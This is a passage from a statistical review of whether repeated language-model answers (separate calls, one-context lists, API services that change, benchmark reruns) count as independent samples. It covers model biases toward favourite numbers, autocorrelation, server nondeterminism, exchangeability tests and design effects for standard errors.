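They also report that results gradually worsened as they made more separate calls, which is harder to explain. If the draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the expected distance from the target cannot rise as the sample grows. The distance therefore rose either by chance or because the service's answers changed during the experiment.

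The two methods also used different prompts, so some of the gap between them could come from the wording. The list prompt described the model as a random-number generator and included an instruction to spread the numbers across the range, while the single-number prompt contained no such advice.

In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) found that some larger models did better when the prompt listed how often each outcome had occurred. The models then generated sets of new outcomes with similar frequencies. A model can do this by copying the proportions in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence that it can draw at random. The models were also sensitive to the names of the outcomes.

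### Favourite numbers and favourite positions

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) examined the bias in separate calls more closely in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a study led by Google DeepMind. The models' answers were often biased toward particular numbers, such as 7 and 42, or toward the middle of a range. When Qwen3-8B was asked to pick a number from 1 to 100 without reasoning first, it always answered 42.

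Models may favour a number like 42 because it is common in training text, but an option's position in the prompt also affects which one they choose. When the options were "left, right, up, down, fire", models tended to choose "up". When the list began "up, down, left, right", they tended to choose "left" and "right". This effect of position is also a failure of order invariance. Shuffling the options before each call would average out the preference for a position, but not the preference for a particular number.

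Much of the bias seems to come from post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Gu and colleagues switched off reasoning and read the probability of each digit directly. OLMo-3-7B-Think gave 69% to the digit 3 and 15% to 7, and Qwen3-8B gave a combined 97% to two digits. The base versions, which had no post-training, gave every digit between 5% and 14%.

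Even the base models were not close enough to uniform to pass a strict test. By a rough calculation, 1,024 draws from the base version of Qwen3-8B would give a chi-square statistic of about 94, and the threshold for rejecting uniformity at the 1% level is 21.7.

In one experiment, the models played a security guard who can inspect one of four servers while an attacker learns the guard's habits. The best policy is to inspect each server with equal probability, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate, and the prompt told the models to do this. Over 1,024 separate calls, their choices were so uneven that an attacker who picked the least protected server would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini-3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5 Flash.

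### How earlier draws affect later ones

Gu and colleagues also had Gemini-2.5-Pro draw digits one at a time with all its earlier draws listed in the prompt. The frequencies were close to uniform, but the draws had a slight negative autocorrelation, meaning that values near each other in the sequence tended to differ more than independent draws would.

One of the printed prompts lists sixty earlier draws. The first ten contain each digit exactly once, and so do the next ten. The probability that ten independent draws do this is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800. No digit in the list appears twice in a row, which would happen with probability 0.9⁵⁹, or 0.2%, if the draws were independent. Yet in its reasoning the model had described the earlier draws as irrelevant.

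When the prompt showed only the latest draw, the model tended to alternate between 7 and a low digit, either 1 or 2. A sequence that alternated evenly in this way would have a mean of about 4.25, close to the correct mean of 4.5, even though most digits would hardly ever appear.

Requests for 1,024 digits in a single response sometimes produced accurate frequencies and sometimes a pattern that repeated every ten digits. Across many responses, each started afresh, the first and second values in the list did not follow the target distribution. In lists of Gaussian draws, the first value always fell within a very narrow range.

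A test of frequencies cannot detect this kind of dependence. For example, exactly half the values in the list 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... are 1s, so it gets the best possible score on a chi-square test against a fair coin. But each value determines all the rest. Two 1s never occur in a row, while for a fair coin a quarter of neighbouring pairs are both 1s on average. The process isn't exchangeable either, because it can produce 1, 0, 1, 0 but never the same values in the order 1, 1, 0, 0.

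The difference matters whenever a calculation uses more than the overall proportions. If the 0s stand for patients whose headaches persisted, the alternating list implies that a clinic never sees three such patients in a row. If patients were independent and had a 50% recovery rate, the headaches would persist in all of any three consecutive patients one time in eight.

For most of their lists, Zhao and colleagues tested only the frequencies of the values, so passing within a single response does not show that those models can draw random samples. A list that is too regular could even pass more easily than a truly random one.

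### The effect on error bars

The variance of the mean of n independent answers is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one answer. Now let r be the first-order autocorrelation, the correlation between each answer and the next. If the correlation at a distance of k answers is rᵏ, the variance of the mean of a long list is multiplied by about

1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

This factor, called the design effect, is the ratio of the variance when answers are dependent to the variance when they are independent. The table applies it to 1,000 yes-or-no answers, half of them yes.

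| Autocorrelation r | Design effect | Standard error of the share | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.54 | 1.16 points | 1,857 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.58 points | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 2.15 points | 538 |

Treating the answers as independent makes the error bars too wide if r is −0.3 and too narrow if r is 0.3. For the alternating list, r is −1 and the formula gives zero, which is right in that the share of 1s hardly varies between such lists.

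Negative autocorrelation can thus make an average more precise, but only as an estimate of the long-run average of answers produced the same way. A thousand balanced digits from one conversation give a very precise estimate of how often GPT-4o outputs 7 in such conversations, but they don't measure how often it does so when asked once.

The correction is also hard to apply. With thirty answers, an estimate of r has a standard error of about 0.18, so −0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero. The correlation also may not fade with distance as the formula assumes. In a list that repeats every ten digits, each digit matches the one ten places earlier, whatever the value of r.

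A more serious failure occurs if a model's copying of its own earlier answers follows the pattern of Pólya's urn. Each long list then looks like independent draws at a single rate, with an autocorrelation near zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 draws. But the rate varies between lists with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, which the user can detect only by generating several lists and comparing them.

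### Resampling and outside randomness

Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, developed a method between the two extremes. It adapts Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that draws from a complicated joint distribution by updating one variable at a time. To draw random numbers, it works as follows:

1. Have the model write sixteen numbers in one pass.
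2. Remove one of them at random.
3. Show the model the other fifteen in random order and draw a replacement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

Choi and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on whole numbers from 0 to 99 and on a Gaussian distribution. With the base model, separate calls gave inaccurate frequencies, and lists written in one pass had high autocorrelation. The Gibbs method matched the target more closely than separate calls did and had less autocorrelation than the lists. The other fifteen numbers presumably show the model what range to cover, while the random order keeps it from continuing a pattern.

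The method worked less well on the instruction-tuned version of the model, where the bias in separate calls carried over into the Gibbs samples. It also takes many calls. Each update replaces only one number in sixteen, so successive sets overlap heavily. Users of Gibbs sampling usually discard the early sets and keep only some of the later ones.

Choi and colleagues prove that the method samples from the same distribution as one-pass generation in a random order if the model meets two conditions. The probability the model gives to the other fifteen values must not depend on their order, and the joint probability of all sixteen must not depend on which value comes last. An exchangeable model would meet both conditions, but language models generally do not. The method then converges to a compromise among the model's individual predictions, which may not all fit one joint distribution.

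Another solution is to supply the randomness from outside. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to convert it into a draw from the target distribution, which requires only arithmetic. To choose among ten digits, a model can multiply the number by ten and round down. Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the test for uniform digits, and those with 8 billion or more also passed for a Gaussian.

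Larger models could also work through a random-number program step by step when given its code and a seed, the number the program starts from. Qwen3-8B got the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 94.3%. When the models had to choose their own seeds, they favoured certain ones, and the bias returned.

Letting a model write and run code is simpler, but it can fail for the same reason. The generated programs usually didn't set a seed, and their environment apparently started from the same state each time, so separate calls gave identical results. Telling the model to take the seed from the current time fixed this when the model followed the instruction, which Gemini-3.0-Pro did more reliably than Gemini-2.5.

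### Repeating a question that has a correct answer

To test the martingale property, Kim and colleagues asked models for a long list of answers to one multiple-choice question. Their prompts told the models to draw each answer independently of the earlier ones.

The probabilities changed anyway. On a question from CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues compare this to the burn-in phase of a simulation, the early stretch that statisticians discard because it still depends on the starting point. They suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it cannot express immediately.

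They reduced the drift in two ways. In answer seeding, they first asked the question in separate calls with an ordinary prompt, then placed one or five of those answers at the start of the list. They also fine-tuned the model so that its early predictions matched the ones it made a few answers later. Combining the two methods worked best. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B was correct on exam questions (TinyMMLU), school science (ARC) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA).

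| Method | TinyMMLU | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 59.2% | 77.8% | 74.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| Asked once with an ordinary prompt | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |

The top row is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model settles on its true belief. Without seeds, the answers were far less accurate than a direct answer, by 28 percentage points on CommonsenseQA. The long prompt may be part of the reason, since it explained how to spread answers over several options and gave examples of mixed lists. But if the prompt affects a model's answers this much, it also at least partly determines the level at which they settle.

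The seeded results suggest that the model imitates its earlier answers. A single seed, which added only one letter that the model had produced when asked directly, raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 50% to 74%. A model that copied the seed would be about as accurate as the direct answers, and the measured accuracy was close to that. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that the earlier answers summarise the model's uncertainty, since they repeat one letter when the model is confident and vary when it is unsure, and that this feedback steadies the predictions.

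Settling therefore does not show that the model had a stable belief before it began. Answers that follow Pólya's urn also settle, at a level that depends on the first few random draws. Seeding the list with answers that favour a wrong option could separate the two explanations. If the model had a stable belief, its probabilities should return to the same level as before, while an imitator's would stay near the seeded answers. Comparing several unseeded lists for the same question would also help, because an imitator should settle at different levels in different lists.

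Repeated answering did improve Llama's log loss on TinyMMLU, from 5.49 when the model was asked directly to 1.07 with five seeds. Giving all four options the same probability would score 1.39. The model was often confidently wrong when asked directly, and spreading probability over more options would help any overconfident model. The comparison does not include simpler ways of doing this, such as raising the temperature.

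The benefit was also uneven. On CommonsenseQA, repeated answers without seeds had a log loss of 1.52, only slightly better than the 1.61 from giving all five options equal probability. For OLMo-3-7B, fine-tuning with five seeds gave a worse log loss on all three sets of questions than asking directly.

Some larger models were also less accurate without seeds. OLMo-3.1-32B got 56% of the CommonsenseQA questions right without seeds and 75% with five.

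### Does seeing earlier answers remove a bias?

Vo and colleagues interpret the effect of earlier answers more favourably. They wrote 36 questions on nine topics, including numbers, politics and sports, and put them to eight models in 30 separate calls and over 30 turns of one conversation. They shuffled the options each time, so a preference for a position could not explain the results. For each answer, they calculated

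B-score = share in separate calls − share in the conversation

For GPT-4o and the digit 7, the score is roughly 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A high score means the model gives the answer much less often when its earlier answers are in the context. Vo and colleagues take this as a sign of bias. A score near zero can mean that the model has a consistent preference, that it reliably gives the correct answer, or that it was unbiased from the start.

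The next table shows how often GPT-4o gave its favourite answer, meaning the one that was most common in separate calls.

| Type of question | Separate calls | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an option at random | 77% | 29% |
| State a preference | 89% | 68% |
| Answer a hard factual question | 68% | 39% |

On easy factual questions, the share barely changed. The wording of the request affected the answers even within one topic. When asked to choose randomly between Trump and Biden, GPT-4o favoured Biden in separate calls but split its choices about evenly within a conversation. When asked to vote for one of them in an imaginary election, it chose Biden consistently in both formats.

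For random choices, asking repeatedly in one conversation clearly gives better proportions, though Vo and colleagues did not report whether the answers came in a predictable order. For hard questions, they suggest that the model reconsiders and reveals a deeper understanding. A simpler explanation is that people usually repeat a question when dissatisfied with the answer, so a model trained on human conversations may respond by trying another option. That would lower the share of the model's favourite answer whether it was right or wrong.

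The B-score can still be useful as a warning. Vo and colleagues decided whether to accept a model's answer by first checking the answer's frequency or the model's stated confidence, then checking the B-score. Adding the B-score check raised the rate of correct decisions on their own questions by an average of 9.3 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from how they chose the cut-offs, because they searched for the highest accuracy and the combined check has two cut-offs instead of one.

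Earlier answers seem to have made GPT-4o less likely to give its favourite answer in these conversations, while the seeds in Kim and colleagues' lists made Llama more likely to repeat answers it had already given. Error bars calculated for independent answers can therefore be too wide or too narrow, and a user can only tell which by measuring the dependence for the particular model and prompt.

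## Whether separate calls are independent draws from one distribution

Separate calls prevent one answer from influencing the next through the prompt. But the service that handles the calls can change between them without its users knowing, so the answers may not be independent draws from one distribution.

### What has to stay fixed

Let θ stand for everything that determines the model's probabilities in a call: the weights, the settings, the software, the hardware and the full prompt, including any text the provider adds. If θ is the same in every call and the software draws fresh random numbers each time, then

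P(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) = p_θ(y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ)

The answers are i.i.d. given θ, and therefore exchangeable. Their independence requires fresh random numbers for each call, because calls that all started from the same seed would return the same answer.

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, argues that repeated answers are not i.i.d. because the tokens within an answer depend on each other and the answers share a prompt and model version. Neither fact makes one answer depend on another once θ is fixed. The formula treats each whole answer as one observation, so dependence among its tokens doesn't matter, and θ already includes the prompt and version. Sharing them matters only when generalising to other prompts or versions.

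If θ varies, the effect depends on how it varies. Suppose 16% of calls reach a faulty server. If the service routes each call at random, the answers are still i.i.d., but from a mixture of the two servers' distributions. If it instead assigns each user to one server for a whole session, 16% of users get all their answers from the faulty server. Each user's answers are exchangeable, so their order does not reveal the fault. If the service moves a user to the other server halfway through, that user's answers are no longer exchangeable.

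### How a commercial service can change

The 16% figure comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three bugs that affected answers from the Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

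Providers also update their systems without announcing it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a week-long study of one endpoint has less than a 2% chance of overlapping with a change, and a three-month study has about a 19% chance.

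The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 a year at the provider Fireworks. These are probably undercounts, because Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

Anyone can download and serve an open-weight model, so the same model name can also refer to different services. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 23 providers of DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. Providers of the same model differed in speed, context length and error handling, though the study did not compare the quality of their answers. A researcher whose gateway chooses the provider may be sampling from several systems.

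Chat products can include the current date in a hidden system prompt, which changes the full prompt at midnight even if the user's question stays the same. If the product also carries over information from earlier sessions, calls that seem separate become a form of one-context sampling.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven systems through their chat interfaces and through their APIs, the channels that programs use. They turned off memory and opened a new chat for each question. Two runs of the same question were either both correct or both incorrect 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chat interface. When they added approximate copies of the chat interfaces' hidden prompts to the API calls, the API rate fell to about the chat interface's level.

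Caching can also keep repeated calls from being independent draws. If a service stores a complete answer and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, a thousand calls with that prompt yield only one draw. Long answers that match word for word at temperature 1 suggest this kind of caching. Many services cache only the intermediate calculations for a prompt and still sample each answer separately.

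### How other users' requests can change an answer

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, traces the main cause to the other requests on the server:

1. Rounding makes a total depend on the order of addition: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.
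2. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. With a large batch, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of addition.
4. The token probabilities therefore shift slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, the shift can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice.

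Given exactly the same batch of requests, the server gives exactly the same results, but a user has no control over the rest of the batch, so the same request can get different results. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that these differences come from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, because the calculations that produce a model's answers normally don't depend on which core finishes first.

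To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Later differences brought the number of distinct answers to 80, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

Using the same order of addition for every batch size made all 1,000 answers identical, but it slows the server down. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar option in SGLang, a program for serving models.

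Outputs that vary at temperature 0 are therefore not random samples from the model's predictive distribution. Rounding can reverse the order of two tokens only if their probabilities are nearly equal, so at temperature 1 the model would presumably have chosen "Queens" and "New York City" about equally often. The 992-to-8 split reflects the mix of batch sizes during the experiment, not the model's uncertainty about the wording, and different traffic could have produced a different split.

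At ordinary temperatures, the random draw of tokens usually affects the output far more than rounding does. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns that answers at temperature 0 are the most consistent but may be the least representative of ordinary use.

Near-ties can help detect changes in a model behind an API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts on which a model gives two or more tokens almost equal probability, then repeats those prompts to see whether the output frequencies change. The method needs only the output text and was tested on 131 endpoints.

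### Does performance vary by time of day?

Heavy traffic could affect answers more seriously if providers switched to cheaper versions of a model at busy times. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for regular changes in quality in one fixed version of GPT-4o. They asked it the same multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, at temperature 1. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 out of 1.

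Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each set of ten scores and used Fourier analysis to break the series into waves of different lengths. Six waves passed their significance threshold, with periods of 7.3 and 5.5 days and of 30.9, 21.0, 9.6 and 8.6 hours. They estimated that these waves explained 20% of the variance and together moved the score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough. Although none of the six had a 24-hour period, they interpret the pattern as a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

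The evidence for this is weak. The threshold allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of about 88 frequencies, so about four would pass by chance. Each reported wave accounts for 3% to 4% of the variance, so four chance waves of that size would explain at least 12% of it.

Sampling noise also seems to explain nearly all the variation. The standard deviation of a single score was 0.260. If every answer were an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, the averages of ten would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068. The study's figures imply that the actual variance was about 0.0069. A cycle that explains 20% of this variance is therefore unlikely, though a much smaller one is possible.

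The study also covers only one question and one model. Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge that it cannot identify a cause. They suggest a comparison with a model running on a private computer, where other users' traffic could not affect the results.

Other data suggest stability. Wang and colleagues checked 50,173 calls with recorded times and found that the hour of day explained less than 0.11% of the variation in correctness, and the day of the week less than 0.04%. An average over many questions could still hide opposing cycles on different questions. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. Replies came faster at the weekend, but average performance stayed roughly the same.

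Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same GPT-4o version over the same months and detected no change. This doesn't rule out a daily cycle, because they compared each 24-hour period with the next, and such a cycle would look the same in both.

### A study run in one afternoon

A thousand calls made in one afternoon may be i.i.d. and still sample only that afternoon's configuration. For the physics question, they would give a standard error of about 0.008. If a temporary fault lowered the average score by 0.03 that day, the researcher would have a precise estimate that was about 0.03 too low. More calls that afternoon would not help, but repeating some of them on other days would. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading calls evenly over a full week, but the evidence for weekly cycles is too weak to make this a general requirement.

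Comparisons between prompts are easier to protect from changes in the service. If a researcher makes every call with one wording before starting on another, the effect of a model update in between will look like an effect of the wording. Randomizing the order of the calls makes it unlikely that a change will affect one wording much more than the other. The service can still change during the experiment, so the result is an average over whatever configurations were in use.

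### Testing a log of answers

A useful log records the time of each call, the provider, the reported model version, the full prompt and the full answer. The simplest check compares early answers with late ones. Suppose eight calls with one prompt return, in order,

yes, yes, yes, yes, no, yes, no, no

The first four answers are all yes, but only one of the last four is. If the answers are exchangeable, all 56 arrangements of five yeses among eight positions are equally likely. In four of them, the first half has four yeses and the second half has one, and in another four the halves are reversed. The probability of a gap this large is 8/56, or 0.14, so a drop from 100% to 25% is weak evidence against exchangeability with only eight calls. With sixteen calls and the same percentages, the probability would be 56/8,008, or 0.007.

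This is a permutation test, the method that Oren and colleagues used to detect test questions in training data. For a longer log, a computer can shuffle the answers a few thousand times instead of listing every arrangement. If the log contains several prompts, the computer should shuffle answers only within each prompt. Chauvin and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare two sets of log-probabilities. Log-probabilities can reveal small changes with far fewer calls than the answers alone.

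Comparing early and late answers can miss some failures. The list yes, no, yes, no, yes, no, yes, no has two yeses in each half. A runs test counts unbroken stretches of the same answer. This list has eight runs, as do only 2 of the 70 possible arrangements of four yeses and four noes, so the probability of eight runs is about 0.03 if every arrangement is equally likely. Unusually few runs would suggest sticky routing or a change partway through.

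An analyst who monitors a service for months will want to check the log repeatedly, but each test at the 5% level is another chance of a false alarm. A betting score avoids this problem. The score is the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new answer at odds that would be fair if the answers were exchangeable. If they are exchangeable, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The analyst can check the score after every call and reject exchangeability at the 5% level as soon as it reaches $20.

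Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman proposed such a test in 2003. It assigns each answer a number, such as its length, and ranks each new answer among all those so far, breaking ties at random. If the answers are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely and earlier ranks do not help predict it. A gambler might multiply the stake by 1.5 whenever a new answer ranks in the longer half and by 0.5 otherwise, which breaks even on average. If an update makes answers longer and eight in a row rank in the longer half, the stake grows by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26.

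The same bets would lose almost all of the gambler's stake during a long stable period. After 100 answers split evenly between the two halves, less than a millionth would remain. Practical versions therefore adjust the bets to recent results or hold some of the stake in reserve.

Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for yes-or-no answers, a gambler who bets directly on the answers, without using ranks, has no profitable strategy that is fair under every exchangeable distribution. They instead divide the probability of the whole log under an alternative chosen in advance by its probability under the i.i.d. coin that fits the log best. If the alternative is that answers switch with probability 0.9, the alternating list has probability 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or 0.239. The best i.i.d. fit is a fair coin, which gives 1/256, so the ratio is about 61. If the answers are exchangeable, the chance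 that this ratio ever reaches 20 is also at most 1 in 20.

### What a passed check leaves open

A log can pass a test because it is too short or because the test measures the wrong quantity. In the first version of his protocol, Żatuchin ran a drift test on a data field that turned out to count the word "Research" in each answer, so passing it would not have shown that the brand recommendations were stable. He has since corrected the error and withdrawn several other results.

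Even a perfect test of exchangeability cannot detect a fault that affects every call equally. A thousand copies of one cached answer would pass every test above, because shuffling identical answers changes nothing. GPT-4o's separate answers to a request for a random digit could also pass, even though about 70% of them were 7.

The log may also come from a different system from the one the researcher wants to study. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, API calls gave more consistent answers than chat interfaces and were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. A stable API log can therefore mislead researchers about what users of the chat product see. It is also a mistake to treat a thousand answers from one model as a survey of a thousand people, which Lin lists among the threats to psychological research with language models. The answers may be independent draws from the model,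 but collecting more of them doesn't show how closely the model resembles the population.

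## Standard errors and sample sizes for model answers

Suppose the drug company asks a model 1,000 times whether patient 51 will recover, in separate calls with one fixed prompt, and 600 of the answers are yes. If the answers are independent draws from one distribution, the standard error of the 60% yes rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. That figure applies only to this prompt, not to other orders of the records or to real patients.

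### Choosing the target

The right standard error depends on what the analyst wants the answers to represent.

| What the analyst wants to know | Source of error besides random draws | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model answers one exact prompt | None | |
| How it answers across wordings or orders | The choice of prompts | More wordings or orders |
| How well it does on a kind of question | The choice of questions | More questions |
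| How people would answer | The difference between the model and people | Answers from people |

Making more calls with the same prompts reduces the error from random draws in every row, but it can bring the total error close to zero only in the first row.

The choice of prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. Lin describes an experiment in which changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had appeared to show. Collecting more answers with the first pair of labels would not have revealed this.

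### Answers nested in orders

Suppose the company puts the patient records into K random orders and collects m answers for each. Let A be the variance of the model's probability of yes between orders, and B the average variance of a single answer within an order. The overall share of yes answers then has variance

A/K + B/(Km)

More answers of any kind reduce the second term, but only more orders reduce the first. The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, November 2026) gives the same formula for simulated survey respondents, with descriptions of people in place of orders.

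The formula can also be written with r = A/(A + B), the correlation between two answers to the same order. The variance is then that of Km independent answers multiplied by the design effect

1 + (m − 1)r

With 10 orders, 100 answers per order and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 1,000 answers give about as precise an estimate as 48 independent ones. The next table shows the same 1,000 calls spread over different numbers of orders, again with r = 0.2.

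| Orders | Answers per order | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error of a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200.8 | 5 | 22.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 20.8 | 48 | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

If the company kept to ten orders and made a million calls, the answers would still be worth only 50 independent ones.

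Answers from separate calls are correlated here only because the target is the average over all orders. The analyst doesn't know whether a particular order favours yes, and each yes under that order is evidence that it does, just as each head is evidence that a coin of unknown bias favours heads. This correlation differs from the autocorrelation within a single response. If the target is one exact prompt, the order is part of the target and the design effect is 1.

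A correlation of 0.2 is high for order effects. When the average probability of yes is one half, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points in that probability between orders. On exam questions, Chlon and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B. For a probability near one half, that gives a correlation of about 0.001, and 1,000 answers from ten orders would be as informative as about 910 independent answers.

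Changes in wording can have much larger effects. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality, differences between models for 41%, and repeated sampling for 11%. The remaining 12% came from prompts that worked better with some models than with others.

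For any one model, these shares imply a correlation of about 0.8 between two answers to the same prompt, so its 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 12 independent ones. For the number of ideas per answer, the correlation is about 0.3, and the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 32. Most of the prompts differed in strategy, for instance by giving the model a creative persona, and only one was mainly a reordering of the information. The correlation would probably be much lower if the prompts differed only in order.

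To get a standard error without estimating A and B, an analyst can treat each order's average as a single observation. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the K averages divided by √K, which would be about 7.2 points in the example with ten orders and r = 0.2. Ten averages give only a rough estimate of their own spread, so a 95% interval should use a multiplier of 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is then about ±16 points, while treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give ±3.

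If there are only a few possible orders, the analyst can use them all. Three answer options have six orders, and averaging over all six equally removes the error from the choice of order, leaving only the B/(Km) term.

Since shuffling requires no extra calls, one answer per order usually gives the most precise result for a given number of calls. With only one answer per order, however, nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from order, because estimating r requires at least two answers for some orders.

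### Benchmark scores

In a benchmark, the groups are questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works mainly with the wider population and treats the questions as a random sample from it. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the score is

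(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is the model's chance of answering a question correctly and E[σ²] is the average variance of a single answer. For benchmark accuracy, Var(x) drops out because the questions are fixed. Suppose the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Even unlimited repetition would remove only two thirds.

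Repeated runs can add less precision on real benchmarks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. For the typical model, the correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 4 for five runs. An analyst who treated all 495 runs with one prompt as independent would get a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for accuracy on new problems. For accuracy on the fixed set of 99, the same interval would be about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation.

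With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate at the 95% level. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%, because the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. These figures are for a temperature of 0.3, and extra runs would probably narrow the intervals more at higher temperatures or on problems of medium difficulty.

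If new problems cost money, it is worth running each problem more than once. Zhou and colleagues estimate that five runs per problem are the best use of a budget when a new problem costs as much as 70 to 90 runs. Two or three runs are enough to estimate the correlation.

Questions can also come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which include the products of errors on different questions in the same group as well as each question's squared error. The table gives standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column is the number of questions multiplied by the squared ratio of the standard errors.

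| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

MGSM has ten translations of each problem, and a model that solves a problem in one language is likely to solve it in others. DROP has by far more questions than MGSM or RACE-H, but its effective number of independent questions is far smaller than RACE-H's.

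Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent without making the score more precise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, a question that the model got right 60% of the time is always right, and one that it got right 40% of the time is always wrong. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of one answer per question at temperature 1, and repeating questions no longer reduces the variance. If a service supplies token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first, using the probability of the correct answer as the score removes the random variation between answers to the same question.

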